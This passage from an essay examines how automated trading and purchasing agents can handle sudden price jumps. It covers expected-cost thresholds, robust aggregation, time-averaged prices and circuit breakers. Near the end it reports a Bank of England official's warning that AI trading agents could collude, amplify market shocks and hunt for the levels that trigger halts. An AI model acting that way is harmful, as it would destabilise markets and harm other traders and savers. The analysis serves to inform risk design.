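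The case is unusual because outsiders knew private information existed. *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the two laboratories' statement that they had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The laboratories did not say whether the weaknesses affect the signatures bitcoin uses. The public evidence that such signatures are broken was weak, but that is only modest reassurance, because people who know of a serious flaw have good reason not to publish it before others can upgrade.

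An agent can still roughly estimate the probability of failure implied by the price. Suppose bitcoin would lose 90% of its value if its signatures failed before an upgrade, and nothing otherwise. The fall from $59,600 to $40,907 is 31%, which would imply a 35% probability of failure. At $48,000, the implied probability would be 22%. Both estimates are too high if forced selling caused part of the fall, and too low if traders were already worried about encryption before the warning. The actual probability depends on which kinds of cryptography the laboratories had broken, which they had not told the public by December 7.

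## What should an agent do while the cause is unknown?

Anyone who owned bitcoin that weekend had to sell it, keep it or buy more without knowing whether its signatures were safe. Two owners who agreed on the probability of failure could still sensibly make different choices if one had a few dollars in bitcoin and the other had their pension in it.

### What a mistake costs

Suppose the purchasing agent has a second order with its usual supplier, for parts it will need next quarter. After the fall in price, it thinks a cheaper substitute is coming with probability 0.6, and it can still cancel. If it keeps the order and the substitute is real, the company overpays by $100. If it cancels and there is no substitute, the cancellation fee and a rushed new order cost $400. The right decision costs nothing in either case, so the expected costs are

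cancelling: 0.4 × $400 = $160

keeping the order: 0.6 × $100 = $60

The agent should therefore keep the order, although it believes that the substitute is probably real. For any probability p, cancelling is cheaper only if

(1 − p) × 400 < p × 100

which means that p has to exceed 0.8. In general, the threshold is the cost of acting on a false signal divided by the sum of the two costs. If ignoring a real substitute cost $1,600 instead of $100, the threshold would be 400 / 2,000, or 0.2, and the agent should cancel even if it thought the substitute was probably a rumour.

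The agent may also be able to wait and check. Suppose an engineer will know the answer for certain by tomorrow. If the supplier ships only a fifth of the order before then, the delay costs $20 when the substitute is real and nothing when it is not, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.6 × $20 = $12. If the supplier ships everything tonight, the delay costs the full $100 when the substitute is real, and the expected cost rises to $60. That is the same as ignoring the signal, because the agent learns the truth too late to use it.

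An agent that can check cheaply needs to be much more certain before it acts without checking. If the delay costs $20, cancelling at once beats waiting only when (1 − p) × 400 is less than p × 20, which requires a probability above 0.95. The 0.8 threshold applies when an agent can't check in time.

Some checks aren't worth even a short wait. Suppose the agent can ask only a forecaster who is right 70% of the time. If the forecaster confirms the substitute, the odds go from 6:4 to 7:2, or 78%. But cancelling tomorrow saves only $80, which raises the threshold for cancelling to 400 / 480, or 83%, so the agent would keep the order whatever the forecaster said. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time could raise the probability to 93%, enough to change the decision. Waiting for that answer has an expected cost of about $33, including the times when the answer is wrong.

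### Acting a little, or asking around

The agent could also cancel part of the order. If both costs are proportional to the amount cancelled, this doesn't help: cancelling half has an expected cost of $110, halfway between the other two. A smaller response pays when large mistakes are disproportionately expensive, as when a factory can work around a small shortage but not a big one. Suppose that cancelling a fraction a of the order by mistake costs 400a², and wrongly keeping the rest costs 100(1 − a)². The expected cost is

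160a² + 60(1 − a)²

which is lowest when the agent cancels 60 / 220 of the order, or 27%. It is then about $44, compared with $60 for keeping everything.

For a trader who borrows, the size of the position before the jump often matters more than any decision during it. A trader with $1,000 of their own money and $4,000 of borrowed money loses the full $1,000 in a 20% fall, and the lender will sell the position before anyone finds out whether the fall was justified. A trader with no debt can wait to find out. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) suggests that smaller debts also protect the market. It used data on 66 real bitcoin flash crashes to build a simulated market, where reducing leverage (borrowing to trade) lowered the crash rate much more than reducing one-sided pressure to buy or sell.

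Another option is to limit how quickly the agent can change its estimate. With a limit of 30 cents an hour, a false price that lasts ten minutes does little damage. However, a real fall of $1.20 takes four hours to register, and anyone who knows the rule can profit in the meantime. If the component's true value rises to $11.20 but an agent selling spare parts can raise its price only to $10.30 in the first hour, it will quickly sell all of them too cheaply. Step limits also give little protection against a persistent false signal, as Lee and Park showed with their pricing agents.

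A separate second source can expose a fault in the first, but the agent won't know which of the two to believe. A third source can help it decide.

The agent can also ask the seller why its price fell. The seller at $8.80 may explain that it needs cash for wages. But a seller with bad news could claim the same, as with the hedgers of 1987, so a promise is better evidence. The agent could ask for the right to return the parts in a month for $8.50 each. Agreeing costs the seller almost nothing if it expects the price to return to $10, but if it knows that the parts will soon be worth $8, it expects to lose 50 cents on each one. The promise is worthless if the seller is so short of cash that it may not exist in a month.

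Finally, the agent can stop trading until it knows more. This keeps a broken feed from causing a long series of bad trades, but it doesn't help a factory that will run out of parts tomorrow. A rival who learns that the agent stops after a 10% fall can also cause such a fall to remove a competing buyer.

### When people are too slow

Many designers would have the agent refer the decision to a person. Suppose that each minute of delay loses $2 if the substitute is real, up to the full $100. A ten-minute wait then has an expected cost of $12. After 50 minutes the expected cost reaches $60, and the agent might as well not have asked. The wait grows when many agents refer decisions. If 200 agents each refer one decision a day and each decision takes five minutes, one person would need almost 17 hours to answer them all.

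Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, drew a similar conclusion in her June 30, 2026 speech, *Agents of change*. She considered it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do, and suggested that finance may need more sophisticated rules about who is accountable (Breeden, 2026). According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned in November that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond.

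Most British financial firms have not given agents that much control. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 80% of full-survey respondents used agents to support decisions that people still made. Business Quarter reports that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had any with broad autonomy.

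A person can make some decisions before the jump happens. For example, the company's buyer could set the $400 and $100 in the calculation above, cap the amount the agent may cancel without approval, and allow it to postpone a delivery by a day whenever it is unsure. Postponing gives the buyer time to investigate, but only if the supplier agrees to hold the stock.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or anticipate what the agents will do. Prices would then become harder to interpret, and a person might misjudge a jump even with plenty of time. Brunnermeier recommends separate markets that preserve a human fallback. The argument is theoretical and concerns where finance may be heading, not present markets.

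### Combining reports when some may be false

An agent with several reports can combine them so that a few false ones cannot move the result far. Computer scientists call this robust aggregation. Suppose the purchasing agent asks seven others what the component is worth, and five answer $9.90, $9.95, $10.00, $10.05 and $10.10.

The agent finds the median by sorting the seven answers and taking the middle one. It finds a trimmed mean by removing the k highest and k lowest answers and averaging the rest. The table uses k = 1.

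| The other two answers | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 and $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| $10.00 and $5.00 | $9.29 | $9.98 | $10.00 |
| $5.00 and $5.00 | $8.57 | $8.98 | $9.95 |

A method tolerates a given number of false reports if that many can never push its result outside the range of the honest reports. The plain average tolerates none, since a single false report of a million dollars could pull it far outside that range. A trimmed mean tolerates k, which is why it fails in the last row. The median tolerates any number below half, so with seven reports it tolerates three false ones, but four could determine the result.

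Now suppose the odd report is true. One of the seven agents has tested the substitute, knows the component will soon be worth $8.00, and reports this, while the remaining agent answers $10.00. The trimmed mean drops the $8.00 and the $10.10 and gives $9.98. The median is $10.00. Both are about $2 too high, and the plain average of $9.71 is slightly closer. The trimmed mean would have been $9.98 whether the lowest report was $8, $5 or $1, because the method discards reports by rank, regardless of why anyone made them.

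This is a serious drawback when a signal has just jumped, because private information usually starts with one agent or a few. The purchasing agent can use the trimmed mean for a decision it has to make now, and separately ask whoever reported $8.00 for the test results. It should also remember that the limits apply to all false reports, including honest mistakes, so the median will also be wrong if five honest agents have read the same false article.

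Sometimes nobody collects all the reports, and each agent hears only from its neighbours in a network. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues studied a rule for this case in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013). In each round, an agent discards up to F of the highest neighbour values above its own and up to F of the lowest below it, then averages the rest with its own. With F = 1, an agent at $10.00 whose neighbours report $9.90, $9.95, $10.05, $10.10 and $5.00 drops the $10.10 and the $5.00 and moves to about $9.98.

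The rule tolerates up to F false reporters among each agent's neighbours if the network has enough connections. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that it has enough if, for any two groups with no agents in common, at least one group contains an agent with 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Suppose instead that there are two clusters of ten agents, and no agent has more than one contact in the other cluster. If one cluster believes $10 and the other $8, then with F = 1 each agent discards any report from the other cluster, and the clusters never agree.

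The informed agent does even worse under this rule than with a trimmed mean, because its neighbours ignore it and it also moves its own estimate away from what it knows. Suppose it starts at $8.00 and its five neighbours are at $9.90 to $10.10. All of them are above it, so it discards only the highest. Averaging the other four with its own value takes it to $9.58. If every agent in the group hears from every other, it reaches about $9.90 after another round, and its test of the substitute then has almost no effect on the network's estimates. An agent with direct evidence should therefore not follow the rule blindly, although a faulty agent that is sure of itself would make the same exception.

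### Averaging a price over time

When there is only one price, the agent can average it over time instead of averaging over reporters. If the component has traded at $10.00 and somebody pushes it to $8.80 for one minute, a 30-minute average falls by only 4 cents. To bring the average down to $8.80, the manipulator has to hold the false price for half an hour, selling to everyone who wants to buy at that price.

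A real price change takes equally long to show up fully in the average. If the component's value suddenly drops to $8.80 and it trades at that price from 10:15, the average is still $9.96 at 10:16 and $9.60 at 10:25. It doesn't reach $8.80 until 10:45.

A short push can still work if it is big enough. One minute at $46 raises the 30-minute average by $1.20, and somebody might manage that on an exchange with few offers. In 2021, Uniswap, a blockchain exchange, introduced a price record that averages the logarithms of prices, which reduces the effect of very high prices. The minute at $46 would then raise the average by only 52 cents. But very low prices have more effect. A minute at one cent would cut this average to $7.94, while an ordinary average would fall only to $9.67. The median of the last 30 one-minute prices resists short pushes in both directions, but after real news it takes about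 15 minutes to move and then changes all at once.

The delay also creates opportunities for abuse. Suppose a lender accepts components as security, values them at the 30-minute average, and lends 60 cents on the dollar. If the true price drops from $10 to $5, the average six minutes later is still $9.00. The lender will then lend $5.40 against a component worth $5.00, and the borrower can keep the money and default. Mango Markets lost money through the opposite error, relying on a price that was too new.

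The lender can prevent borrowers from exploiting either a brief upward push in the price or a stale average by using the lower of the current price and the average. This hurts honest borrowers, because a false low price then immediately reduces the value of their collateral and may cause the lender to sell it.

### If every agent waits, or all use the same trigger

Any of these precautions can be sensible for one agent but harmful when every agent adopts it. Suppose a distributor has to sell 1,000 components today to pay wages. Normally, ten agents would each buy 100 at about $9.90 apiece. If nine of them wait until they know why someone is selling, the tenth can buy the components for $8.00 each. The nine then see an unexplained fall to $8.00 and have even more reason to wait.

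Each agent also has a reason to leave the checking to others, since it would rather learn the cause from the price than pay an engineer to find it. Traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's market have the same incentive, because prices reveal some of what informed traders paid to learn.

An agent can still make an offer without knowing the cause. If the component is worth $8 with probability 0.6 and $10 otherwise, its expected value is $8.80, so a buyer could offer somewhat less than that instead of withdrawing. The buyer has to allow for who will accept. If sellers with bad news always accept such an offer and others accept half the time, three-quarters of acceptances come from sellers with bad news, and the component is worth $8.50 on average when the offer is accepted. An offer of $8.40 still leaves a small expected profit and gives the distributor a better price than $8.00.

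A shared trigger also makes agents easier to manipulate. Say 200 agents all stop buying when the price falls by 5% within a minute. On a thin exchange, a manipulator might cause this fall by selling 300 components at an average of $9.75, which costs him $75 if they are worth $10. With most buyers gone, he can buy 1,000 from distributors who have to sell, at perhaps $9.00 each, and gain $1,000 when the price recovers to $10. If the agents' triggers were spread evenly between 3% and 15%, the same fall would stop only a sixth of them. The agents may all use 5% simply because nobody changed the default.

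In Saurabh Kohli's simulation of automated wealth management, which replayed the stock returns of the 2020 crash, AI agents managing 10% of the market made the fall about 8.6 percentage points deeper. Varying the agents' triggers, slowing their selling and capping their share of total trading reduced this to about 2.5 points. These estimates are rough because each setup was run only three times, and the 2.5-point figure could be anywhere from zero to about 5. In slow declines such as 2008 and 2022, the agents did not make the final low deeper.

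Speed contributed too. Agents that checked risk daily and traded at once caused roughly one and a half to two times as much extreme selling as a system with the same views that reviewed each client once a month. Adding random noise to the agents' views made matters worse. Kohli's results therefore support giving agents different selling rules rather than deliberately giving them different opinions. The results come from a model, and nobody has tested these measures together in a real market.

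### Halting the whole market

Waiting costs an agent less when an exchange halts everyone at once. An agent that stops alone risks missing a good price because others keep trading. If nobody can trade, each agent can spend fifteen minutes checking the news and lose much less. In the cancelled-order example, a halt can cut the cost of the delay from $100 to $20. The five-second pause in 2010 was too short for checking, but it let buyers return.

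The objection is that traders may rush to sell before the halt begins. If the market is down 6% and trading stops at 7%, someone who planned to sell this afternoon will sell this morning. Their sale brings the halt closer, which gives the next seller the same reason to hurry. Subrahmanyam modeled this in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In a later model by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), a halt rule lowers prices and makes them more volatile, which raises the chance that the market reaches the limit.

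The clearest apparent case of such a rush is from China. A rule that took effect on January 4, 2016 paused trading for 15 minutes if the main share index moved 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved 7%. The index fell through both limits that day and again on January 7, when the market closed about half an hour after opening. Once trading resumed after the pause, the index fell the remaining two percentage points in only a minute or two. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

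The two limits were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the pause had good reason to do so immediately. But investors were also worried about China's currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so the index might have fallen a long way even without the rule.

Trading halts seem to have worked better in the United States. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, and a second halt comes only at 13%. The rule halted trading four times in March 2020. The index closed below its halt level on three of those days, by as much as five percentage points on March 16, and somewhat above it on the fourth. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. Exchanges have an interest in that conclusion, and nobody can know how those days would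 have gone without the halts. March 2020 is also a poor test of whether traders rush to sell before a halt, since three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening.

Price limits on individual shares have given researchers many more cases to study. In Taiwan, where a share could not move more than 7% in a day, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no such acceleration on the Spanish exchange, where reaching a limit led to a short auction instead of preventing further trades. The difference makes sense if traders hurry because they fear being unable to trade. An agent that knows a pause will be short and end in an auction has less reason to sell early.

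### The Bank of England on AI trading agents

In the same June speech, Breeden asked whether AI trading might need market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. The worry was that agents would respond alike to the same prompts or triggers and make market stress worse. Breeden raised this as a question for research and did not propose a rule. Breeden also noted that trading firms seemed to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though that could change quickly, and asked whether designers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

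The Bank of England has been looking for evidence through simulations. In April, Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the tests would focus on herding that could amplify a sell-off. In June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, announced a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank as partners. The aims in BIS's *Project Logos* include comparing the models with simple rule-based traders, finding out what makes the models act alike, and testing interventions.

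Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, has described a less accidental danger, that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports this warning, and the Bank of England's *Speeches* lists Hall's *Principals and Agents*, given at a workshop on quantitative finance on November 11, 2026. Hall had explained one way this might happen in a May 2024 speech covered by Reuters (2024), saying that neural networks might learn that it pays to amplify an outside shock.

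The two dangers need different precautions. If agents sell together only because they happen to have the same settings, varying the settings helps a great deal. An agent that has learned to profit from a panic would look for the levels at which others sell, and a published trading-halt limit of 7% would be one of the easiest to find. An exchange could draw the limit at random each day from between 6% and 8%. The agent could then not be sure that its last few sales would trigger a halt, but honest traders would start to worry about a halt at 6%.
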